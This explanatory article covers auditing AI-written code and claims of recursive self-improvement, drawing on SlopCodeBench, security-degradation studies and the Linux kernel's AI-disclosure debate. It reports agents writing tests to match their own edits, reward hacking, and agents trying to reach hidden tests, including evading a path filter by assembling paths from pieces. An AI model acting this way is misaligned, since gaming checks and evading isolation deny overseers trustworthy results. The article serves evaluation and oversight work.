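# Auditing code that AI edits repeatedly and verifying claims of self-improvement

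## What it means to audit AI-edited code and to verify self-improvement

In a software audit, someone other than the author examines whether the code and the records around it support the author's claims. Programmers have audited one another's work for decades, usually with the author available to answer questions, but a growing share of new code has no such author. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that AI wrote more than 80% of the code going into its codebase as of May 2026. Some AI systems also edit the program they run on. Self-improvement of that sort is a series of code edits, so verifying it requires much of what an audit requires: a record of the edits, a way to test them, and an earlier version to compare against.

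### One change to one function

Suppose a town library runs a small program to manage its loans. The program's files are stored in a repository, which also keeps the history of their changes. One function, `late_fee`, takes a book's due date and return date and calculates what the borrower owes at 20 cents a day. The repository also contains a test suite, a set of short programs that call the function with known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. For example, the tests check that the fee is 40 cents for a book two days late and zero for a book returned on time.

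One day the program crashes because a clerk asked for the fee on a book that was never returned and so had no return date. The library gives the problem to a coding agent, which consists of a base model and a harness. The base model is a trained language model that takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary program around the model. It gives the model instructions, tools and memory, runs the commands the model writes, and feeds the results back. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count a model as an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when it is invoked only once.

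The agent adds a line that sets the fee to zero when the return date is missing. It writes a test that expects zero and runs the suite, and every test passes. It then saves the change as a commit, which records the author, the time and the exact lines that differ. Finally, it opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main code. A librarian sees that the tests pass and merges it.

A week later, another agent is asked to list everyone who owes money. It calls `late_fee` and keeps the borrowers whose fee is above zero. A month after that, an agent uses the list to stop debtors from borrowing. No test has failed, but people who never return their books now owe nothing, don't appear on the list, and can borrow as much as they like.

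### Tracing, checking and understanding

An auditor could ask whether anyone can trace each change to the library, whether anyone can check that the change does what its author claims, and whether any person understands the whole program. People often treat these three questions as one.

Once somebody notices the problem, they can find its source in minutes by tracing the history from the borrowing rule back to the list, and from the list back to the commit that introduced the zero. But the history doesn't show whether zero was the right fee, and nothing in it would prompt anyone to check.

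Checking a change requires a standard from outside that change. The new test confirms the commit's narrow claim that it stops a crash. But the function is meant to calculate what a borrower owes, and for an unreturned book the only test is the one the agent wrote to match its own edit. The library never wrote down the charge for a lost book, so the passing tests show only that the code does what the agent decided, which may not be what the library wanted. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the same point about AI training: a loop becomes closed when its targets, evaluators and evidence all come from one family of models and no independent signal of correctness enters. A loop can work without humans if it has such a signal. For example, a program can get better at chess by playing against itself because the rules of the game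 determine who won.

Code is understood only if some person understands it. The librarian understood a one-line fix, and perhaps somebody understood the list, but nobody knew that a zero now meant either "returned on time" or "never returned at all". Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. In an internal discussion quoted in the essay, an Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

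Code can also have one of the three without another in other ways. A lone programmer may understand every line of a program that has no recorded history, and a mathematical proof can establish that code meets its specification even if no reader can follow the code. The three also require different amounts of human effort. The repository records changes as a by-product of ordinary work, and computers can run tests in bulk, but a person has to read code to understand it, and that reading takes just as long when the code becomes easier to write.

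It is easy to overstate how much checking a person does. Chen and colleagues sort systems by who validates a change. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews each change. With a "human on the loop", an automatic signal such as a test suite validates changes, while people audit outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a "closed loop", the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review. The librarian was nominally in the loop but in practice only passed on the test suite's result. Chen and colleagues say every improvement loop rests on the claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment. The library's test suite could do so for every kind of book except one.

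### Four claims about improvement

If the agent edits its own harness instead of the library's program, the steps are the same (change a function, run the tests, commit, merge), but the next round runs on the edited code. One such round is a generation, and the chain of versions leading to a given version is its lineage.

In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent at time $t$ as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the parameters of the base model and $\Sigma_t$ is the harness, which they call the scaffold. Editing the harness changes only $\Sigma_t$, while training the model changes only $\theta_t$. The distinction matters for any claim of *self*-improvement because many self-editing systems never change the model, which provides most of the agent's ability.

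People who report on such systems, or on the laboratories that build them, make claims of four different strengths:

1. Authorship: AI writes much of the code.
2. Score: an edited system scores higher than the version before it.
3. Editing ability: the edited system is better at making the next edit.
4. Acceleration: a developer's overall progress speeds up because of this.

Verifying the authorship claim requires only a count of lines, with a stated rule for which lines to include and how to credit those that both a person and an AI worked on. The count does not measure quality. AI wrote all of the new code in the library, and the program got worse. The count also does not show that the AI itself changed. An agent that writes code, runs a test and repairs an error is working in a loop, as *When Intelligence Learns to Invent Itself* points out, but its underlying intelligence may be the same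 afterwards.

To support the score claim, a developer has to run the old and new versions on the same tasks, with the same base model and computing budget. Each version needs more than one run because language models give different results from run to run. The tasks should include tests hidden from the agent. Otherwise the gain may come from reward hacking, in which the agent raises the score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. An ablation, a rerun with one component removed, then helps show which edit produced the gain.

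A higher score does not show that the system has become better at editing itself. A harness that tries each task five times and keeps the best attempt will often score higher, even if the changes it writes to itself are no better than before. Salvaggio (2026) raises a broader doubt in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Recent training methods reward models for answers that a computer can check, such as code, and progress on these tasks does not show that models are advancing in the other ways that self-improvement would require.

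A rising curve of scores over many generations looks like evidence of better editing, but it isn't. Write $S(A)$ for the score of agent $A$ on a set of tasks, and $G(A, P)$ for the average gain when agent $A$ gets a fixed budget to improve a program $P$. The score claim is

$$S(A_1) > S(A_0),$$

while the claim about editing ability is

$$G(A_1, P) > G(A_0, P).$$

An editor that adds two points each generation raises the score from 20 to 40 in ten generations without becoming a better editor. Conversely, an improving editor may show shrinking gains if it fixes the easy faults first. The direct test is to give the old and new agents the same starting program and the same budget, then compare the results. Unlike plotting a curve, this requires extra runs that don't advance the lineage.

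Even a proven gain in editing ability may not speed up a whole laboratory. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If programming takes half of a developer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the total time falls to $0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55$ of what it was, so the work goes about 1.8 times faster. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers write more code and run more experiments, but warns that overall progress will probably not keep up with those two measures. The company also had much more computing power than the year before, which could account for some of the extra experiments.

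The acceleration claim therefore needs a measured rate of progress, an earlier period to compare it with, and a way to separate the effect of AI from that of more chips, money and staff. A laboratory that doubled its computing power might speed up without using a self-editing agent. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, two researchers describe an economic model of AI research that they built with seven economists. They write that its most uncertain relationship is the extent to which more capable AI models would raise the rate of algorithmic progress. The acceleration claim depends on that relationship.

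### Good's argument

The idea that machines might improve machines is much older than coding agents. The mathematician Irving John Good set it out in talks in 1962 and 1963 and published it in 1965. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, reproduces the main paragraph. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, on the condition, often omitted in later quotations, that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

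Good's machine surpasses humans at everything from the start, so his argument doesn't directly cover an agent that is good at some programming tasks and poor at choosing research problems. The argument also moves quickly from one better machine to an explosion of them. For the process to continue, each machine must be a better designer than its predecessor, by enough to offset any rise in the difficulty of the next step. The philosopher David Chalmers made this missing assumption explicit in 2010 and called it the proportionality thesis. As reproduced in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), the thesis holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. For agents, the corresponding assumption is that a higher score brings greater editing ability, which needs to be measured for each system.

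In an early discussion of machine self-improvement, Good (1962) worried that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better machine to replace it, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger".

Later working programs were more modest. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, stored its own problem-solving rules as pieces of code that it could modify and test. Ren and colleagues recount a 1987 criticism that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. Theorists later proposed designs that would not need this human judgement, such as the Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help.

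### What laboratories now mean by the term

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for what a "seed AI", an AI built to understand and modify itself, would do. Companies now use the phrase, often shortened to RSI, in several different senses. In Anthropic's essay, it means an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and the company says "we are not there yet". OpenAI, in a policy blueprint that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, sees early signs of RSI in today's systems, "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI". Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), likewise writes in *An Alien Mind* of machine intelligence playing a growing part in its own development. The same evidence could therefore show that RSI has begun in OpenAI's sense and has not begun in Anthropic's.

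A single author can also use more than one definition of self-improvement. Cunningham records that Jack Clark, who co-wrote the Anthropic essay, has separately distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI compounds the labs' productivity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines it as a system improving its own architecture, training or code, then using the improved version to make further improvements. This definition is close to the claim about editing ability.

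Critics object that the loose definitions cover ordinary programming with AI help. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many observers saw a large gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that would manage the whole process of their own improvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, makes a similar point, though not as a criticism, in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). He says that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. On that reading, a kind of RSI has long existed and the term no longer describes anything new.

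Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, gives the most specific version of the complaint. In 2008, Yudkowsky used "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI rewriting the algorithm it thinks with. Present models have no special insight into their own workings, so Lermen expects automated research to consist mostly of what human researchers already do: curating data, tuning settings and building better training tasks. A system that understood itself could improve very fast and might be able to preserve its goals as it changed, whereas one that builds successors it does not understand works through slower feedback and may pass on something other than its own goals. Lermen still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially, but objects to the label and the predictions people carry over with it.

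Agents that edit their own harness fit neither side of this distinction well. They rewrite their own source code, but that code is the readable wrapper around an opaque base model, which stays unchanged.

The two researchers in the METR note found that people use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement, feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or fully autonomous growth. They decided not to use it as a technical term and to ask instead how strong the feedback is. Chen and colleagues keep the term but draw its boundary according to how success is judged. In "bounded self-refinement", a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. In "open-ended" RSI, it also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. Nearly all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind.

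This last boundary is the most practical one for an auditor, who can see from the repository which side of it an agent is on. An agent that may edit `late_fee` but not its tests has a fixed standard to meet, while one that may edit both can make every test pass whatever the function does. The library's agent had already done a little of this when it wrote a test to match its own zero.

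## What happens to code when agents keep extending their own work

The zero that an agent wrote into `late_fee` did no harm until later agents built on it. Most coding benchmarks would miss a fault like that because they test an agent's code after a single task. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write a program and then extend it several times as new requirements arrived. "Slop" is slang for bulky, low-quality AI output.

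### How SlopCodeBench works

The benchmark has 36 hand-written problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a specification of what the program must now do. In the problem `code_search`, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for exact text or character patterns. The next checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++ files. Later ones add searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and three more languages. An agent can meet these new requirements just by adding code if it kept its Python-specific logic in one place from the start, but if it spread that logic through the whole program, it has to rewrite much of the program.

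If $x_i$ is the specification at checkpoint $i$ and $y_i$ is the code that agent $\pi$ produces, then

$$y_i = \pi(x_i, y_{i-1}),$$

where $y_0$ is an empty folder. The conversation does not carry over between checkpoints, so the agent can learn about its earlier decisions only by reading its own code, much as an auditor would. The specifications cover only inputs and outputs and leave the choice of files and functions to the agent. They include some examples, but the agent never sees the tests.

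Other multi-step benchmarks usually restart from human code. Some take their steps from the commit history of a mature open-source project, where people had already made the main design decisions. Others replace the agent's code with a reference solution before each new step, which removes bad decisions before they can affect later steps. In both cases the agent never has to build on its own design, so a model that designs badly but patches well can score highly.

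SlopCodeBench counts a checkpoint as strictly solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. One uncaught error at the second checkpoint can therefore cause every later checkpoint to fail. An "isolated" score leaves out the earlier tests, and a "core" score uses only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows.

### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their main measure starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has complexity 1, and each `if` or loop adds one. If `late_fee` checks whether the return date is missing and then whether the book is late, its complexity is 3. Each function $f$ has a mass that combines its complexity (CC) with its source lines of code (SLOC):

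$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}.$$

Because of the square root, a function four times as long has only twice the mass. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with complexity above 10:

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,\text{CC}(f)>10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}.$$

The paper's clearest example comes from `forge`, a command-line program for managing computing resources. Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 wrote a `main()` function, where the program starts, that had 38 lines and a complexity of 13. Eight checkpoints in, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The first version used a standard Python library to read the options that a user types. The last version used a hand-written loop instead, with two branches for each of seven options, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. The agent never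 wrote a shared helper to replace the repeated branches.

Suppose the rest of the program consisted of five helper functions, each with complexity 4 and 16 lines. These helpers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Their combined mass is $5 \times 4 \times \sqrt{16} = 80$. Erosion at the first and last checkpoints would then be

$$\frac{13\sqrt{38}}{13\sqrt{38} + 80} \approx \frac{80}{160} = 0.50, \qquad \frac{92\sqrt{240}}{92\sqrt{240} + 80} \approx \frac{1425}{1505} \approx 0.95.$$

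The example also shows a weakness in the measure. A function with complexity 92 makes 91 decisions. Splitting it into thirteen functions with seven decisions each would give every function a complexity of 8 and reduce erosion to zero, although the program would still make all 91 decisions. The change might well be an improvement, since shorter functions are usually easier to read and test. But erosion measures how complexity is distributed across functions, so a program can score zero and still be very complicated.

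Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{|\,\text{flagged lines} \cup \text{duplicated lines}\,|}{\text{total lines}}.$$

A line is flagged if it matches one of 137 patterns that Orlanski and colleagues wrote, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once.

### What 15 models did

Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models with a short prompt that asked only for a program meeting the specification. No model solved any of the 36 problems from start to finish. The best, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, solved 14.8% of the checkpoints under strict scoring, 28.1% when earlier tests didn't count, and 66.8% when only the core tests counted. The agents mostly built what the specification described but missed cases that it only implied.

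Across all models, the core pass rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the average cost of a checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2. Poor earlier code may have caused some of both changes, but the later checkpoints may also be harder in themselves.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. The added verbosity was mostly copying, since the share of duplicated code nearly doubled while the density of flagged patterns hardly changed.

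Software normally grows more complex over time, so these numbers should be compared with a human baseline. Orlanski and colleagues collected 473 open-source Python repositories and sampled up to 30 commits from each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion added per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Verbosity added per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
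| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Human projects became more verbose almost as often as agents' programs did. The larger difference is in how quickly this happened, but that comparison is loose because the steps are different. An agent's step is a checkpoint that adds a feature to a small program, while a human project's step is the gap between two sampled commits, sometimes in a repository with two million lines, where one bad function barely changes the average.

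The difference in erosion levels is better evidence. It doesn't depend on how popular the human projects were, since those with fewer than 100 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity) had about the same erosion as those with over 10,000. But people had kept maintaining all of these projects, while the agents' programs were only hours old. A fairer baseline would be human programmers working through the same 36 problems, which the study did not include.

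### Newer models

Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's funders, runs the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, which by November 2026 listed several successors to the models in the paper. GPT 6 Astra had the highest strict score, 16.3%, and solved three more checkpoints than GPT 5.5. Opus 5.5 scored 14.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 13.3%.

The strict rule explains much of the plateau in these scores, so the plateau doesn't show that agents have stopped getting better at this work. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, tested four other recent models on 35 of the problems and measured the fraction of hidden tests that each final program passed. On that basis, they describe the benchmark as near saturation. Most tests pass, but nearly every checkpoint fails at least one.

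Code quality has not clearly improved either. Average erosion among the newest models on the leaderboard ranges from 0.47 for Fable 5.1 to 0.79 for one setting of GPT 6 Sol, compared with 0.49 for the older GPT 5.5. More reasoning seems to help. Opus 5.5 had erosion of 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at a much higher setting, which cost about four times as much. Verbosity looks better, with GPT 6 Astra scoring 0.16 at its higher setting, below the average of the human repositories. These figures are averages over all checkpoints, so they don't show whether the newest models' code still gets worse as a program grows.

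### Whether eroded code causes later failures

Programmers dislike huge functions because they are hard to understand. A speaker quoted by Snorkel AI described code with ten `if` statements and seven levels of nesting, where it takes "more work to try and figure out what's going on" than to rewrite everything. In SlopCodeBench, high erosion at one checkpoint did not predict failure at the next, as would be expected if agents had the same difficulty. Erosion had a correlation of −0.018 with the next checkpoint's pass rate and a weak correlation of 0.167 with its cost. The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 for pass rate and 0.502 for cost.

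SlopCodeBench's erosion measure can also conflict with other measures of structure. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) uses eleven structural metrics to compare how agents change two program architectures. The amount of change depended on the architecture, and the erosion measure pointed in the opposite direction from the study's own metrics.

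A more direct experiment changes only who wrote the existing code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, used tasks from four benchmarks. They removed the bodies of certain functions from real projects, had an agent write new ones, and kept only the versions that passed the tests for existing behaviour. An agent then tried to fix the same reported issue twice, once on top of the agent's version and once on top of the original human code.

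The agents did worse on agent code than on human code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The drop was largest for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, and smallest for bug fixes. Patel and colleagues ran each case only once, and some combinations covered just 16 tasks, so the individual gaps are uncertain. The overall direction is clearer, because in 64.3% of the 454 cases where the agents succeeded with only one version, it was the human one.

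When the agent had changed how the code checks its inputs or handles errors, the odds that only the human version succeeded were 1.83 times as high. In one typical case, the human code stops with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's code fills in a default and continues. The library's agent made the same change when it had the code return zero for a book with no return date. Differences in complexity or length between the two starting versions did not predict which one would succeed.

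Such changes do not explain most of the gap. Patel and colleagues had another model examine the failures, and it traced only about a fifth to a change in input checks or error handling. The experiment also covers only two steps, with models from 2025 and early 2026. The issues and their tests came from the human projects, so they may favour code that behaves like the original in ways no earlier test checked. Even so, the result is stronger evidence of maintenance difficulty than any rise in erosion, and it suggests that a reviewer should look at defaults and error handling before counting branches.

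*SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of continuing development on existing projects, contains similar cases, in which agents' patches passed the tests but put logic in the wrong part of the program or weakened the interface that other code relied on.

### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues tried asking three GPT models for better code, using two longer prompts. One listed habits to avoid, including functions that do everything, deep nesting and long chains of `if` and `else`. The other told the agent to plan first, write a simple solution and then tidy it. They repeated each prompt at every checkpoint.

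With the list of bad habits, code quality was better from the start, and GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The code still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint at about the same rate as without the list, except for GPT 5.4's code, which improved over its runs. The prompts raised costs by about 12%, and GPT 5.5 strictly solved 18 checkpoints with the list, compared with 29 without it.

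Chapados and colleagues got a very different result by giving agents feedback as they worked. After every turn in which an agent changed code, their tool measured the changed functions and sent the agent a list of those with complexity above 6. To separate the effect of the measurements from that of repeated advice, they also ran agents that received the same advice after every turn but no numbers.

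With the complexity report, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models. With only the reminder, it ended between 0.43 and 0.70 for three models and at 0.046 for the fourth, Claude Haiku 5.5. Orlanski and colleagues had concluded that prompting improves initial quality but does not stop the decline. That seems to hold for a prompt at the start of each checkpoint, but not for specific feedback after each edit.

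Erosion is calculated from the same complexity numbers that the agents saw, so they could lower it by splitting functions, and they often did. When Chapados and colleagues merged every single-use helper back into its caller, only 8–18% of the reduction in erosion remained for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The agents also made some real simplifications, as the total number of branches fell by 14–21% for those three models and verbosity improved. In a manual check of the 20 largest reductions from the DeepSeek and GLM runs, 17 had split the code into sensibly named pieces that could be tested separately.

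Although the code was cleaner, none of the four models showed a detectable change on the hidden tests, and a joint analysis of the combined complexity and test-coverage feedback could not rule out a small loss in correctness. Chapados and colleagues suspect that these programs are too small for good structure to help, which is plausible but untested. A team can also schedule agents to clean up code at intervals, as OpenAI does on a large codebase discussed later.

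The study also shows that keeping tests hidden from agents takes a lot of work. On SlopCodeBench, agents made many attempts to reach material outside their workspace, and operating-system isolation blocked them all. On another benchmark, Commit0, the researchers at first relied on a filter that looked for forbidden words in file paths, but the agents routinely got around it by assembling the paths from pieces. Chapados and colleagues had to discard 36 runs in which agents had reached hidden material or finished library code.

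### Security over repeated revisions

Ordinary tests may miss a security flaw, so a program can become less safe without its pass rate falling. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten samples of C and Java code that had passed expert review and checks by several scanning tools. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to improve each sample over ten rounds, feeding each result into the next without human intervention. Separate chains of prompts asked for speed, new features, better security, or simply better code.

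Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. Since the original samples had no known flaws, that percentage must be relative to an early revision. Samples averaged 2.1 flaws of any severity in the first round, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. In one chain where the prompts asked for speed, the model removed a memory bounds check in the first round, and by the seventh it had written its own memory manager with several serious errors. Prompts for new features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 38 for prompts about security. The security prompts made the code safer in only 27% of rounds.

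The experiment was deliberately set up as a bad case, since the model had no new requirement to meet, no tests to run and no scanner results to read, and had to return something every time. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports a similar decline over 96 chains of GPT-4o revisions, and the decline occurred in 28.6% of the chains whose prompt explicitly asked for stronger security. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so neither rate should be assumed to hold for current agents.

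Revisions look better when the model gets outside feedback. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) adapted the experiment to Terraform, a language for describing cloud servers and their settings. After each round, a scanner checked the file against a standard list of security rules and returned the failures to the model. Over 5,968 runs of up to five repair rounds, the best pass rate reached so far rose from 73% to 83%.

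Agyekum and Santos point out that a best-so-far score can never fall, even if a later round damages the code. The actual rate peaked at 83.4% in the fourth round and slipped to 82.6% in the fifth. In 13.8% of runs, at least one rule passed and then failed in a later round. Many of those cases were ambiguous because a rule can apply to several parts of a file and pass for some while failing for others. In 3.3% of runs, a rule went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere. The true regression rate probably lies between the two figures, since the narrower count misses partial failures, such as one of two storage areas losing its encryption.

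This is the best evidence here that repeated AI revision can improve security, but the scanner that guided the repairs also produced the score, so flaws outside its rules would not appear. Agyekum and Santos cite an earlier result on general code in which using a scanner as a gate raised hidden degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%.

Newer agents may also leave finished code alone. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), running an agent again on its own output usually changed nothing, and 80.7% of runs in one group and 69.1% in another left the code unchanged after the first round. Agents can still make changes if a user keeps asking for them. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), agents repeatedly asked to refactor mostly made ordinary edits, added more code than they removed, and sometimes undid their own earlier work. Real refactoring operations, such as moving or renaming a function,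 made up only 7.2–20.6% of the results, depending on the model.

### Agent code in real projects

Benchmark runs last only hours. Evidence from real projects, which people work on for years, is mixed. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) summarises a study of open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor. The projects sped up for a while, but warnings from code-checking tools rose 30% and complexity rose 41%, and both increases outlasted the speed gain. Another study it summarises found 18% more warnings and 39% higher complexity after projects adopted agents. The paper itself reports a smaller loss of quality in projects that keep written instructions for AI tools in the repository.

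The choice of agent also matters. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and from people working in the same repositories, and follows the merged changes for 90 days. On several measures, the agents differed more from one another than from the people.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that AI-generated files were changed less often than human-written ones, and that the changes were smaller. The code may have been good, or few people may have used it, or nobody may have understood it well enough to change it. The study could not rule out either of the last two explanations. An auditor should therefore be careful when interpreting a file history with few changes. The library's `late_fee` would have had such a history until someone noticed the missing debtors.

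*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that the same code from Devin, an autonomous coding agent, can appear to last longer than human code or to need changes sooner, depending on how researchers count. Results also vary widely between projects. In one project, people or agents later modified 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of the lines written by humans. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%.

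In both studies, people still did most of the upkeep of AI-generated files, making about 83% of the later changes in the first and almost 90% in the second. Such comparisons depend on knowing who wrote each line, but code that a programmer pastes from a chatbot and commits under their own name is counted as human-written.

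## Recording where each change came from, in the Linux kernel and in build systems

For most of 2026, the Linux kernel project asked contributors to label any change that AI had helped them make. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Its developers email proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, and the maintainer of each part of the code decides which patches to accept. The project merged its first rules on AI assistance on 10 February 2026, according to the rules document's history log. By November it had dropped the label, but it still required a person to take responsibility for every patch.

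### What a sign-off certifies

Every kernel patch ends with at least one "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name and email address. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, introduced the procedure in 2004. In the commit *Start documenting the sign-off procedure in SubmittingPatches*, he wrote that its purpose was "to improve tracking of who did what" as patches pass through several layers of maintainers. Each maintainer who passes a patch on adds another line, so the finished commit shows the route it took.

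People who sign off agree to the Developer Certificate of Origin, which the kernel's instructions *Sign your work* set out in full. They certify that they created the contribution at least in part and have the right to submit it under the project's licence, that it builds on earlier work whose licence allows this, or that they received it from someone who certified the same and have not changed it. They also agree that the contribution and their sign-off are public and that the record may be kept indefinitely, as the copy in OfflineIMAP's *Developer's Certificate of Origin* shows. The certificate concerns legal rights and does not cover whether the code works.

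*AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, bars AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, sign off personally and take full responsibility. If an agent could sign off, a copyright owner with a complaint might find that nobody was responsible for the patch.

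Contributors may struggle to sign honestly, though, because they usually can't tell whether a model has reproduced someone else's code from its training data. Red Hat, which sells Linux systems, noted that this kind of concern had led some projects to prohibit AI-assisted contributions, according to Virtualization Review's *Linus Torvalds Says Linux Kernel Is Not an Anti-AI Project* (2026). The kernel accepts such contributions and leaves the risk with the person who signs.

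### The argument over the "Assisted-by" tag

The sign-off does not show whether AI was involved. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, traces the debate about disclosure to a talk in June 2025 by the kernel developer Sasha Levin. Levin had used a large language model (LLM) to generate a patch, which surprised the maintainer who had accepted it. Another developer, David Alan Gilbert, then proposed a tag for such patches. One person in the discussion asked what automation would ever use the tag, and called the choice of tool "a detail of patch creation methodology".

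Later that year, maintainers agreed at a summit that people must be accountable for patches, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The resulting rule in the kernel documentation asked for a tag naming the agent and model version, such as `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`.

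Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for recording the model. The project could find the affected commits if a court ruled that a particular model's output infringed copyright, or if a model turned out to be prone to certain security flaws. Corbet did not know whether either use would prove valuable.

Christian Brauner, another maintainer, described the model names as free advertising for software companies that added little or no useful information, in the patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026). Theodore Ts'o, quoted in a reply by Carvalho Chehab (2026), raised the practical problem that some developers use unreleased models whose names are not public. By September, the Linux kernel documentation specified only `Assisted-by: LLM`. This removed the advertising but also ruled out both of the uses Corbet had described, which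 require the model's name.

Jeff Layton wanted to remove the tag altogether. In a message quoted by Pinchart (2026), Layton argued that many people tried to follow the rule but not everyone did, and that the data had no clear purpose. In an exchange that Layton (2026) quotes, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, asked only for a "signal" that someone had used an LLM, to help with reviewing the patch. Lorenzo Stoakes asked whether incomplete compliance made a rule worthless, since no kernel rule was followed by everyone.

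Enforcing the tag was harder to defend. In another thread on the tag, a developer pointed out that a contributor can deny using AI, and that even a patch with many signs of it offers no definite proof. Corbet reported that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches.

In July, 706 commits in the first test release of Linux 7.2 carried the tag, about 5% of the total. By October, the share was about 10% of 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The rise could reflect more AI use or better compliance. Neither figure measures how much AI developers used, and low compliance makes a missing tag nearly useless as evidence. Suppose that AI helped with 40% of commits, an illustrative figure, and that 10% carried the tag. Among the untagged commits, the share with AI help would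 then be

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.10}{1 - 0.10} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Reviewers can still learn something from a tagged commit, so Stoakes had a point. But the untagged commits could not be used as the human-written sample when comparing AI and human code.

In October, Levin proposed dropping the AI tag requirement, and Kroah-Hartman now agreed. Laurent Pinchart objected that clear expectations were worth having even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use, and suggested sarcastically that the project might as well ban compilers. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, considered the change certain to go ahead. By early November, the project's rules on coding assistants no longer mentioned the tag.

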